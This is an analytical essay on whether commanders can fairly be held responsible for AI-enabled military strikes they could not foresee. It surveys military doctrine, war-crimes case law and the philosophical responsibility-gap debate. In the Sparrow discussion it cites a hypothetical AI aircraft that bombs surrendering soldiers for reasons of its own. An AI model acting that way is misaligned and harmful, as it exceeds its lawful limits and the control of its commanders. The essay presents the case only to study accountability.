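# Holding commanders fully responsible for AI-enabled strikes they could not foresee

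## What full responsibility means and what operators cannot foresee

Armed forces hold commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do, even if the commanders did not order it, see it or know about it. This doctrine of full responsibility is much older than computers, and armed forces now extend it to units that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, rank or attack targets. When an AI system contributes to a wrongful strike, people in the chain of command answer for it, because software cannot. Hardly anyone disputes that last point, but people disagree about whether the rule still provides real accountability when those in charge could not predict what the system would do, or merely provides someone to punish.

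Faster strike decisions have made the dispute pressing. In 2020 a U.S. military exercise, Project Convergence, combined four AI algorithms with new networks and cut the time between detecting a threat and launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to the law professor Chris Jenks (2022), in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, sketches a scenario in which an officer must decide at such a pace. An ally's model recommends a strike on a target, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. Intelligence staff whom the officer has never met have spent sixteen hours building the target's file. The officer has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has thirty. The officer authorises the strike, which goes without problems, but spends the next six months wondering what standard applied,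 because Australian doctrine had not yet published one.

The debate involves two kinds of system. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The philosopher Thomas Simpson quotes that definition in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, then turns to the less notorious kind, the decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or courses of action while a person formally decides. In military shorthand that person is "in the loop", as the Australian officer was for ninety seconds. Someone who watches a system and can stop it is "on the loop", and with a fully autonomous weapon the human is "off the loop".

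### The doctrine in its texts

The bluntest statement of full responsibility is in *The Commanding Officer* (2002), a chapter of U.S. Navy Regulations. It makes the captain's responsibility for the command "absolute" unless a competent authority lifts it or the regulations provide otherwise. Captains may delegate the execution of details, but doing so "shall in no way relieve" them of responsibility for the safety and efficiency of the whole command.

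The same chapter has a rule about harbour pilots, the local navigators who come aboard to guide a ship, that fits decision-support software rather well. A pilot is "merely an adviser to the commanding officer", and having one aboard relieves nobody of responsibility. In the Panama Canal, however, the pilot has control of the ship's navigation and movement, so the adviser rule does not apply. The U.S. Navy also makes a captain's authority "commensurate with" his or her responsibility. So even the absolute version of the doctrine assumes that captains can command what they answer for. The adviser rule therefore suits an officer who can in practice refuse a program's advice, but an officer who cannot is closer to a captain in the Panama Canal.

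The U.S. Army's *AR 600-20 Army Command Policy* (2026) states, "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." They delegate authority and responsibility to subordinates, and may hold those subordinates responsible in turn, but they keep overall responsibility. A colonel and a sergeant can therefore both answer for the same act.

British policy spreads responsibility more widely. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), humans "retain responsibility and accountability" for the use of AI, but the behaviour of a system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". Officials must name a responsible person for each thing that contributes to an outcome, including the correctness of the data used in machine learning. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible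 Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires one "Accountable Officer" at a time throughout every stage of a system's life, with a written record of each handover. The department's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, so the accountable person may have bought the system but never fired it. These officers remain accountable when they delegate, and officials must be able to attribute all outcomes to an identifiable colleague.

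That last promise, that somebody will always answer when AI is involved, sets a stricter standard for AI than for people. Jenks points out that when humans alone make the decisions, armed forces accept that a lawful strike may kill civilians who then have no remedy, and that investigators often cannot attribute an error to anyone. He was writing about the Pentagon's 2020 principle that humans remain responsible for the "outcomes" of its AI, and he is unsure why the standard for AI is stricter. One possible reason is that a flaw in a model recurs wherever the model runs, while a soldier's misjudgement happens once.

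### Four things called responsibility

People also use "responsible" in different senses, and one of Jenks's examples helps to distinguish them. In it, the visual identification component of an armed AI platform misidentifies a school as an enemy command post, and the platform strikes the school.

The commander's superiors can act first, through military accountability. The commander answers to the chain of command and can face an inquiry, reprimand, relief from command or loss of career without a criminal conviction. Under the U.S. Army regulation, a senior commander may relieve a junior one after losing confidence in the officer's ability to command because of misconduct, poor judgment, inability to complete assigned duties or "other similar reasons". A general must approve the relief in writing, and if it rests on a formal investigation, the officer gets a chance to comment beforehand.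 Nobody has to prove that the officer meant or foresaw the harm. Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) defends this severity with the case of a captain who loses her command after her ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep in her stateroom. In Filler's account, leaders lose their posts only when they have failed to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision.

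Criminal liability also requires mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Even command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates, applies only to those who knew or should have known of the crimes. For Jenks, criminal liability depends on what was reasonably foreseeable. Nobody is criminally liable for the strike on the school if nobody could have foreseen it, but the commander may well be liable if he or she learns of the mistake, sends the same platform out again and it keeps hitting the wrong buildings.

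Moral blame, which concerns whether a person deserves reproach, can differ from both. Whether the commander deserves reproach for the school does not depend on whether it ends their career. Simpson argues that "blameworthiness gaps", harms for which no one is properly to blame, can arise even when a human approves every recommendation. Filler, following the political theorist Michael Walzer, adds that leaders who order justified harm still carry a "moral remainder", something to answer for in conscience although the order was right.

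A state can also be responsible for a strike, even when no individual is guilty. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, a state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and owes compensation when they break the rules. If the strike on the school breached the law of armed conflict, the attacking state owes reparation, even if the commander is not found guilty of anything. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake is a breach.

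A general who says after such a strike that "the commander is fully responsible" usually means military accountability, but the families of the dead may reasonably take this as a promise of criminal justice.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

In describing autonomous systems, the UK Ministry of Defence says that their overall activity may be predictable while individual actions may not be. The ministry also accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour from AI, even in the operating conditions it was designed for. Designers may be unable to explain a particular output in human terms, but they can test the system and learn its overall level of risk.

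Suppose testers find that a target-recognition program gets 2% of its identifications wrong. A headquarters that acts on 300 of them should expect about six errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.98 to the power of 300, or roughly one in 430. The staff can therefore foresee that some identifications will be wrong, and about how many, but not which ones. If the commander is to blame, it must be for choosing to rely on the program at that error rate, since it is hard to say what he or she did worse in the six wrong cases than in the 294 correct ones.

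Scrutinizing each recommendation more closely helps only so much, because a good recommendation can look like a mistake. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to expert commentators. By the program's own estimate, a human had a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing it. Later commentators credited it with winning the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military decision-support systems to show it too, with recommendations that look wasteful or dangerous but turn out to be right. Commanders who reject whatever looks wrong therefore lose the advantage that justified buying the system, but if they learn to trust strange recommendations, they will also trust some that are errors.

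The problem is worse when a system is used in conditions unlike those of its tests, because then even the error rate is unknown. Filler imagines developers who train an algorithm in cities, where it learns to flag certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, civilians ordinarily behave that way, so the algorithm picks out farmers while performing exactly to specification. Filler blames the human who relied on the certificate without judging the context, which seems fair if that person knew where the training data came from. British project teams must tell operators what operating context a system is meant for.

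Holding the commander fully responsible seems less fair in a case Jenks describes, where a weapon adds to its own target library from radar images as it loiters, after the official weapons review. An enemy can use ruses to teach it the wrong thing. Even if the commander was carefully briefed, the weapon has changed since the briefing.

The remaining kind of error arises between systems. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its teams to consider "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures", meaning faults that appear only when programs feed one another. Suppose one program reports a phone's last known position, which may be an hour old, and another ranks strike options on the assumption that every position is current. Both pass their own tests, but no team was assigned to test them together, and a missile hits a house that the target left forty minutes earlier. The number of pairs to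 test also grows quickly, from six with four linked programs to 190 with twenty. In such cases, the people in charge may not foresee even what kind of error could occur.

### Four questions to ask of each case

Whether blame after such an error amounts to accountability depends on four questions.

1. Did the person have real control over what happened?
2. Could he or she have known enough to act otherwise?
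3. Did consequences fall in proportion to control, on seniors and designers as well as operators?
4. Did the process find the cause and fix it?

Control has to be judged over a long period. Filler's sleeping captain had none at the moment of impact, but she had plenty beforehand, when she drilled the watch and wrote its standing orders. A commander with an AI system has much less of this earlier control, because other people chose the training data and decided how much risk of error to tolerate. Jenks notes that those tolerances are already in the system when it reaches the commander, and may not match the commander's own. Filler's reply is that users may not ethically or lawfully use a system they cannot reliably understand in a given setting. That is a good answer for an officer who is free to leave the system switched off, but an officer whose superiors have ordered its use has less choice.

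The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that drafted the Pentagon's principles, assumed that commanders' decisions to use AI would be voluntary, intentional and "informed". A decision is informed only if the person making it has information that could change what they do. Someone who knows that a program gets two in every hundred recommendations wrong can keep it away from crowded streets or demand a second source before each strike, but can't tell from the error rate which recommendations are wrong. The general's decision to put the program into service can therefore be informed even when the captain's decision to approve a strike is not.

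Proportion matters because blame tends to fall on lower ranks. Even Filler, who thinks the doctrine is sound, warns of "moral car washing", in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, and their subordinates are held accountable instead.

Filler distinguishes accountability, which requires a person to answer for a system's output, from traceability, the ability to reconstruct from logs how the system reached it. An armed force can have either without the other. Under the British rules, staff must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Relieving a commander neither withdraws the software nor gets it reviewed. Under the U.S. Army regulation, the successor takes over all orders in force and all the unit's public property, which would include the program that misidentified the school.

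In the cases that follow, "scapegoating" means blame that fails these questions, whatever the motive, so a board of honest officers who follow every regulation can still scapegoat someone.

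## What courts require before they convict a commander

Under the doctrine of full responsibility, commanders can lose their command or career over harm they neither intended nor suspected. Criminal courts require more to convict, whether the charge rests on command responsibility or on the commander's own part in an unlawful attack. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that helping to cause an autonomous weapon's wrongful attack is not enough without a guilty state of mind.

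The exact requirement depends on who prosecutes. The main treaties are Additional Protocol I of 1977, which updated the Geneva Conventions, and the Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United Kingdom and Australia have joined both. The United States has joined neither, so an American commander is much more likely to face a court-martial under U.S. military law than an ICC trial.

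### Answering for a subordinate's crime

The modern rule goes back to the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops massacred civilians and prisoners on a huge scale. An American military commission sentenced him to death, and he asked the U.S. Supreme Court to intervene. The majority refused in *In re Yamashita* (1946), and the Americans hanged him within three weeks. The majority held that he had an "affirmative duty" to take "such measures as were within his power and appropriate ..." to protect prisoners and civilians.

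The Yamashita case gives only limited support to the idea that commanders are criminally liable for whatever their troops do. The justices decided whether the military commission could try Yamashita and whether the charge described a violation of the law of war. Citizendium's *In re Yamashita* quotes a passage in which the majority expressly declined to consider what he had done to prevent the crimes, or whether it was enough. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that nobody had charged Yamashita with ordering the atrocities or even knowing of them, and that American forces had done their best to destroy his control over his troops. The same objection applies to a commander who is held responsible for a system that he or she cannot control.

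Later treaties are more precise about what the commander must have known. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under their command or control. Article 86 makes superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they did not take all feasible measures against it when they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen. Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute is somewhat stricter on military commanders, who are liable if, in the circumstances, they "should have known" of the crimes. A commander who avoids bad news by never asking for reports could be convicted under that wording.

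Prosecutors must first show that a superior–subordinate relationship existed and that the superior had effective control, which rank alone does not establish. According to the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), the ICC's trial judges defined effective control as the "material ability" to prevent or repress crimes or refer them to the authorities. The judges looked at whether a commander could issue orders and have them followed, discipline or remove people, open investigations and withdraw forces from the field.

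Prosecutors must then prove that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take "necessary and reasonable" measures against them. Under Article 28, the crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Spadaro lists measures that courts have recognised, such as training troops in the law of armed conflict, obtaining reports on whether operations were lawful, and planning operations to make crimes less likely. Commanders need only do what is within their power at the time, so a commander who took reasonable steps is not guilty merely because the steps failed.

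The Bemba case shows how hard this can be to prove. In October 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led the Congolese rebel movement MLC, sent troops into the Central African Republic. Over the next four and a half months they murdered, raped and pillaged. In 2016 the ICC's trial judges convicted him as the troops' commander, but two years later the appeals judges acquitted him, three to two. According to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, a central reason was that the trial judges had not fully appreciated the limits on what a "remote commander" could do to investigate and prosecute troops in a foreign country.

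The acquittal was controversial. The expert on ICC Forum thought the majority had set the bar "quite low", given that the statute requires "all" necessary and reasonable measures. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* found that the majority had not adequately addressed several issues raised by the remote-commander argument. The two dissenting ICC judges (2018) would have upheld the conviction. If other judges follow the majority, a commander who relies on a distant contractor's software could argue that investigating it was beyond their power. The argument would be weaker if the commander could have ordered staff to stop using the software.

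The ICC's 2018 appeal judgment also matters for systems that make many small errors. The majority treated Bemba as convicted only of the specific acts that the trial judges had found proved. The prosecutor had argued that the charge covered murders, rapes and pillaging by MLC soldiers in general, and that individual incidents were only evidence. The majority rejected this because a conviction on those terms could cover every such crime in a territory of more than 600,000 square kilometres. On the majority's approach, a charge against a commander would have to identify particular strikes, not just "the civilian deaths that the program caused this winter".

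### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility is an appealing way to deal with autonomous weapons because "should have known" is easier to prove than intent. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias (2020) argue that the existing doctrine can cover these weapons. In Spadaro's account of their argument, a commander can control an autonomous weapon in a way that resembles control over soldiers, by withdrawing or replacing it and by limiting its targets, area and hours of operation. Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that a subordinate need only carry out the prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians. A superior may still be responsible when a soldier has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, so they think a machine's lack of a guilty mind need not protect its commander.

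Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon. A captain can withdraw a howitzer or restrict where it fires, but no one considers the howitzer a subordinate. Legal excuses are exceptions for people who could ordinarily commit crimes, which a machine cannot do because it can never form a guilty mind.

Her best argument is that after a crime, a superior must punish the offender or refer the case to the authorities, but no commander can discipline a program and no court can try one. Treating the weapon as a subordinate would therefore mean removing these duties from the doctrine. That seems right under current law, but some scholars want to change the law. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), for example, propose in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that courts recognise "digital subordinates" and reject strict liability, which requires no guilty mind.

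Human subordinates still operate these systems, but they often commit no crime either. In Spadaro's reading, which she acknowledges others dispute, a commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a complete crime, including its mental element. Suppose a lieutenant approves a strike because she honestly believes a screen that shows an ammunition truck, but the truck is carrying families. If the lieutenant has committed no crime, her colonel cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. A court would not reach the lower "should have known" standard, even if the colonel should have known that the program confused the two kinds of truck.

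Somewhat perversely, the less the operators understand about the program, the harder it is to show that they committed a crime, and the safer their superiors are under this doctrine. Spadaro responds by insisting on the duties that commanders already have. They should train operators in how the system works, how it can malfunction and how to switch it off. They should also understand it well enough themselves to tell whether it can be used lawfully. As in Jenks's example of the school, a first malfunction puts everyone on notice, and the commander may then have to stop using the system until engineers have fixed it.

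### Answering for the attack itself

A commander who approves a strike, or orders staff to act on a program's recommendations, may be directly liable even if no subordinate committed a crime. The prosecution must prove the commander's own state of mind. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) opens with an autonomous, torpedo-armed system that patrols a set region for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. In Crootof's view, if the system is just another weapon, the person who deployed it is liable only if they intended civilian harm or foresaw that it was reasonably likely and used the system anyway.

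Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, most crimes require intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Spadaro notes that the ICC's appeals judges have read those words as requiring virtual certainty. A commander who thinks that a strike might hit civilians does not meet that test, even if the risk is considerable.

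The war crime of attacking civilians, which the statute describes as "intentionally directing attacks" against them, may require still more. The international lawyer Marta Bo writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that ICC judges required direct intent in a 2008 decision in the Katanga case. On that view, the attacker must be aiming at civilians. Someone who aims at a rocket launcher and expects to kill the family next door has not committed this crime. They may have committed another, that of launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

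Additional Protocol I is less demanding. It prohibits "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack where this causes death or serious injury. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) interpreted "wilfully" in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of the general who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years while they sniped at and shelled the city's inhabitants. The judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, which they described as accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it. It excludes ordinary negligence, where a person acts without thinking about the consequences.

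The tribunal's appeals judges later confirmed this in the Strugar case, as quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a legal resource on international crimes. The ICC might not accept recklessness, because its own statute, the Rome Statute, is worded differently. The Case Matrix Network comments that recklessness may not be enough under that statute for the related crime of attacking protected buildings.

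*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) shows why this dispute matters with the example of an operator supervising an autonomous weapon that is programmed to attack tanks. The weapon attacks a bus full of civilians, and the operator does not suspend the attack, although he could have. If he never noticed the risk to the bus, he was at most negligent. If he noticed the risk and let the attack continue, he was reckless under the Galić test, though he neither wanted the weapon to hit the bus nor was virtually certain that it would. Prosecutors would also have to establish that failing to stop a weapon counts as attacking.

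Most commanders in such cases would plead a mistake of fact. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant only if it negates the mental element of the crime. If the crime requires the defendant to know that the people targeted are civilians, an honest belief that they are soldiers is a defence. On the usual reading, the belief need not be reasonable, though a court is less likely to accept that the defendant held it if the reasons for it are poor.

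The Galić judges required an attacker's belief that the target was a combatant to be reasonable as well as honest. When someone's status is in doubt, soldiers must treat that person as a civilian. To convict, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person in the attacker's position, with the same information, could not have believed the target was a combatant. The judges also wrote that the attacker must have been aware, or "should have been aware", that the victims were civilians, which sounds a lot like the negligence they had just excluded. The ICTY's own digest of the judgment omits "should have been aware".

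An officer who relies on a program with a good record has a strong defence in almost any court. The defence is weaker if the officer believed the program despite obvious contrary evidence, especially in a court that follows Galić.

Careless attackers may break the law without committing a crime. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan attacks to take feasible precautions, such as verifying targets and choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm. Spadaro points out that breaching this duty is not a crime under international law, although the state may be responsible for the breach.

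### U.S. offences that require only negligence

American military prosecutors ordinarily charge their own troops with offences under the Uniform Code of Military Justice rather than with war crimes, and some of those offences require much less proof. To prove dereliction of duty under Article 92, they must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it. Neglect is enough, even if nobody was hurt. Navy prosecutors used this charge after the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017.

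Under Article 134, negligent homicide is an unlawful killing through simple negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same circumstances. The conduct must also have harmed good order and discipline or discredited the armed forces. Involuntary manslaughter, a more serious offence, can rest on culpable negligence, which is simple negligence combined with a disregard for consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

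In principle, these offences cover much of the conduct between a war crime and an innocent mistake. If a standing order requires a second intelligence source before every strike, a commander who tells the staff to skip it commits dereliction, even if every missile hits the right target. Negligent homicide is harder to apply to combat, because the killing must be unlawful. Civilian deaths in a strike that complied with the law of armed conflict do not qualify, however foreseeable they were.

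The accused must still have been personally negligent. A commander who did everything a careful officer would have done, and whose system then failed in a way nobody had foreseen, has a defence to all these charges but may still be relieved of command.

### A thousand nominations a day

Suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets a day, of which 98% are correct. A headquarters strikes all of them, and every error means an attack on civilians. The commander knows the error rate and can therefore foresee about 20 such attacks a day. But as in the smaller example of 300 identifications, the commander cannot foresee which strikes these will be, because nobody knows which nominations are wrong.

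A prosecutor would be very unlikely to prove intent in the ordinary sense, because the commander wants to hit combatants and would gladly remove the 20 errors from the list. Accepting those errors may be callous, but it is different from aiming at civilians.

Knowledge is harder to settle, because it depends on whether "the attack" means a single strike or the whole day's strikes. The commander is 98% confident that each target is lawful, and so is far from virtually certain that any particular one is civilian. Over the whole day, however, some strikes are virtually certain to hit civilians, so a prosecutor might argue that the commander knew this would happen "in the ordinary course of events".

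Judges would probably resist that argument. Under the Bemba majority's approach, the prosecutor would have to identify particular strikes, and the commander knew only the 2% figure for each of those. Reasoning from daily totals would also treat lawful campaigns as crimes. An artillery commander who fires thousands of shells in a long campaign can be practically certain that some will go astray and kill civilians, but this alone does not make the campaign a crime. If a court treated the day's strikes as one attack, the totals could still matter in assessing whether the expected civilian harm was excessive.

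Recklessness is the commander's greatest legal risk. On a literal reading of Galić, anyone who approves a nomination with a known 2% chance of error accepts that civilians may die. But the same judges allowed attacks on people whom the attacker reasonably believes to be combatants, and 98% confidence would often make the belief reasonable. Much depends on how easily the commander could have reduced the risk. Suppose a two-minute check of recent video would catch half the errors. Checking 1,000 nominations a day would take about 33 hours of work, or five analysts on seven-hour shifts. A headquarters able to strike that many targets could surely provide five analysts, and a commander who knew this and refused would look reckless. If no useful check existed, the case for recklessness would be much weaker.

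Bo doubts that even this standard would cover most cases. She examined it in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), including the civil-law concept of *dolus eventualis*, which applies to a person who foresees a possible result and accepts it. According to the Asser Institute, the research centre in The Hague where she works, she concluded that such lower forms of intent could still not be enough in most cases where humans and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what the humans perceive and understand about the risk.

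To prove negligence, a prosecutor would compare the commander with a careful officer who had the same information and alternatives. If human analysts get 5% of their identifications wrong, replacing them with a program that gets 2% wrong is hardly careless in itself. Striking 1,000 targets a day when the staff can check only 200 may be. International courts would not convict for negligence of this kind, but a U.S. court-martial could if the prosecution proved a specific duty or an unlawful killing.

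The result changes if someone hid the error rate. Suppose the developer advertises "98% accuracy", meaning that the program correctly classifies 98 of every 100 people it scans. It scans 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It flags 980 of the fighters, but it also flags 2% of the 99,000 civilians, or 1,980 people. Two-thirds of the people it flags are therefore civilians, although the advertised figure is true. A commander who believes that only one in fifty of them is a civilian has made an honest mistake of fact, which rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness.

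The commander might still be negligent, since a careful officer would ask what the 98% was a percentage of. The excuse would also soon stop being credible. At 1,000 strikes a day, reports from the ground should show within days that something is badly wrong, and a commander who collected no such reports would struggle to explain why.

The developer who concealed the true rate seems far more blameworthy, but convicting the developer of a war crime is difficult too. Spadaro notes that prosecutors would have to prove the developer's own guilty mind, a causal link to the crime and a connection with the armed conflict. They would also have to show that the law of armed conflict applied at the relevant time, but developers often finish their work before the war begins.

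Now suppose the rate was disclosed but the commander ignored a warning. An analyst reports that in one valley the program is mistaking water tankers for fuel trucks, and that 30 of its last 40 nominations there were wrong. The commander orders ten more strikes in the valley without extra checks. If the rate holds, each has a 75% chance of hitting civilians, and the chance that all ten are lawful is about one in a million. No reasonable person could still rely on the program there, so the commander was at least reckless under Galić.

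At the ICC, the defence could still argue that 75% is not virtual certainty and that the commander was aiming at fuel trucks. But the Galić judges accepted that attacks that don't distinguish between civilians and military targets may count as direct attacks on civilians, and ten strikes that relied on a program known to be wrong three times in four come close to that. The warning could also make command responsibility relevant again. If the officers who approved the strikes had read it too, they may have committed crimes that the commander knew about and could have stopped. But if the commander kept it from them, they may be innocent, and the commander would have to answer directly for the attacks.

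### Heller and Bo on whether the gap is new

In the basic version of the example, 20 groups of civilians may be attacked every day without anyone having committed a crime. Many critics of autonomous weapons see such a responsibility gap as a reason to prohibit them. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), who disputes objections to these weapons based on their not being human, thinks the critics overstate the gap. Soldiers also make honest mistakes, and courts don't convict them. His examples, quoted by Bo, are a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians, and a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes to be an enemy tank. Heller thinks the gap matters only if it is larger with autonomous weapons than with soldiers alone, and he expects it to be smaller because the machines will misidentify fewer targets.

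Bo accepts that the gap already exists and that courts have heard few cases about unlawful attacks of any kind, but she objects to treating the gap as inevitable. She thinks it exists partly because lawmakers have concentrated on intended harm and governments have lacked the will to pursue other kinds. Drawing on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, she describes how responsibility can disappear even without AI. The officer who estimates casualties feels that the commander wanted a low figure, the commander trusts the estimate, and both can blame the intelligence when civilians die.

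She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Armed forces publish little about how often their people misidentify targets, and a program's accuracy in tests may not hold in a new battle. It also makes little sense to count a mistaken strike as either a human error or a machine error, because people label the training data, the program learns from their labels, and an officer then relies on its output.

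Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the comparison is difficult but unavoidable. All weapons have error rates, soldiers make errors, and no army can train its people for every situation. He cites research on decision-making under stress and statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. If the weapon's unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable errors, he sees no moral case against it. Heller concentrates on civilian harm and does not return to who is responsible for the errors that remain.

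Heller is right that under existing law, an officer who honestly mistakes a bus for a tank has the same defence whether the image came from binoculars or software. His prediction that the gap in responsibility will shrink is less secure, because the gap depends on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Suppose human analysts nominate 50 targets a day and get 5% wrong, which makes two or three errors. A program that nominates 1,000 and gets 2% wrong makes 20. Each nomination is more reliable, but there are eight times as many wrongful strikes for which nobody may be guilty. Heller could answer that the program also finds far more genuine targets and may shorten the war. That could reduce total harm, but the gap in responsibility would still have grown.

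Bo makes a good case that governments could narrow the gap, but she is less specific about how. She expects prosecutors to turn from people who carry out attacks to people who fail to supervise them, and courts to ask which risks a commander could foresee and understand. When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so these are predictions. Spadaro and Crootof warn against convicting commanders for behaviour they could not predict, because doing so would abandon the principle that nobody should be punished without fault.

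An honest mistake may also be harder to investigate when a program is involved. Investigators can ask a soldier who fired on a bus what he saw and why he took it for a tank, and they can test his answers against the light and the distance. An officer who approved the 613th nomination of the day may have believed nothing about that target except that the program was usually right.

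## Arguments for and against responsibility without foresight

A court's decision does not settle whether an officer deserves blame for an error she could not have picked out in advance. Suppose a colonel does everything her army requires. She reads the test reports on a targeting program, trains her staff in its known faults, demands a second source for every strike and stops whenever anyone reports a problem. Even with these checks, about 2% of strikes hit the wrong people. She approves 35 strikes in a month, and one of them, against a target that looked no different from the others, kills a family.

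### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer passes control to the user by specifying what a machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

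Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. He imagines a Mars rover that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to choose its route. One day it falls into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer chose a suitable algorithm and wrote it without mistakes. The rover chose its route partly from data it had collected after landing. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, so they are bound to make errors that no engineer could have removed beforehand.

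One reply is that people can know how often the machine goes wrong. Matthias rejects this in a footnote, writing that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, the figure is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. He seems to dismiss error rates too quickly. A driver who speeds through fog is to blame for taking the risk, even though he does not know whether he will hit anyone. The colonel knew the error rate, so she could foresee this kind of error, but not which strikes would go wrong. Matthias gives a good reason not to blame her for singling out that family's house, but she might still be to blame for taking a 2% risk 35 times.

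Matthias assumes that society can't do without learning machines, but armies could decide not to use them in weapons. He also notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. That is reasonable when a rover is lost, but much less so when a strike kills a family.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a five-step argument about responsibility, using the example of an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has made no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

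1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not predict. Parents, similarly, do not answer for their grown children.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target, because the commander's orders did not determine what it did.
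4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

The third step matters most for the colonel, and it depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be enough like firing long-range artillery, where gunners know that some shells will land off target and the officer who decides to fire is responsible when they do. His argument concerns machines that act on something like beliefs and desires, and revise them with experience. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too immature to punish but make decisions that their commanders do not control.

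A program that mistakes a family's house for a command post is closer to the artillery, so on Sparrow's own reasoning the colonel is still responsible for the decision to fire. His argument would excuse her only if she had sent out a much more independent machine. He is less sure about people who rely on AI to inform their own decisions. He asks, but does not answer, whether anyone can still hold a pilot responsible for shooting down an aircraft that software wrongly marked as hostile.

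The first step is also open to doubt. Sparrow defends it as a matter of respect, arguing that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. But he accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. Simpson thinks that some person or institution is always responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon, but may not deserve blame. He would allow such weapons if they put civilians at less risk than an army without them would, and at as little risk as the technology permits. If the colonel's program meets those conditions, perhaps nobody is to blame for the family's death.

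### Is using the system the culpable act?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think the gap is irresolvable "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists". James Kraska of the U.S. Naval War College belongs with the deflationists. In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), he argues that commanders are accountable for every means of warfare they employ, including AI weapons, so they answer for selecting, overseeing and using such weapons. Military superiors, civilian superiors and courts-martial can all impose sanctions.

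This establishes that someone will always have to answer, but Matthias and Sparrow could accept that and still doubt that the person deserves blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four things people may mean by a gap: nobody is fairly to blame, nobody can explain the decision, the public gets no explanation, or nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Kraska's rule helps most with prevention, because a commander who expects questions has a reason to be careful. But it does not enable the colonel to explain why the program picked that house, and it does not show that she did anything wrong.

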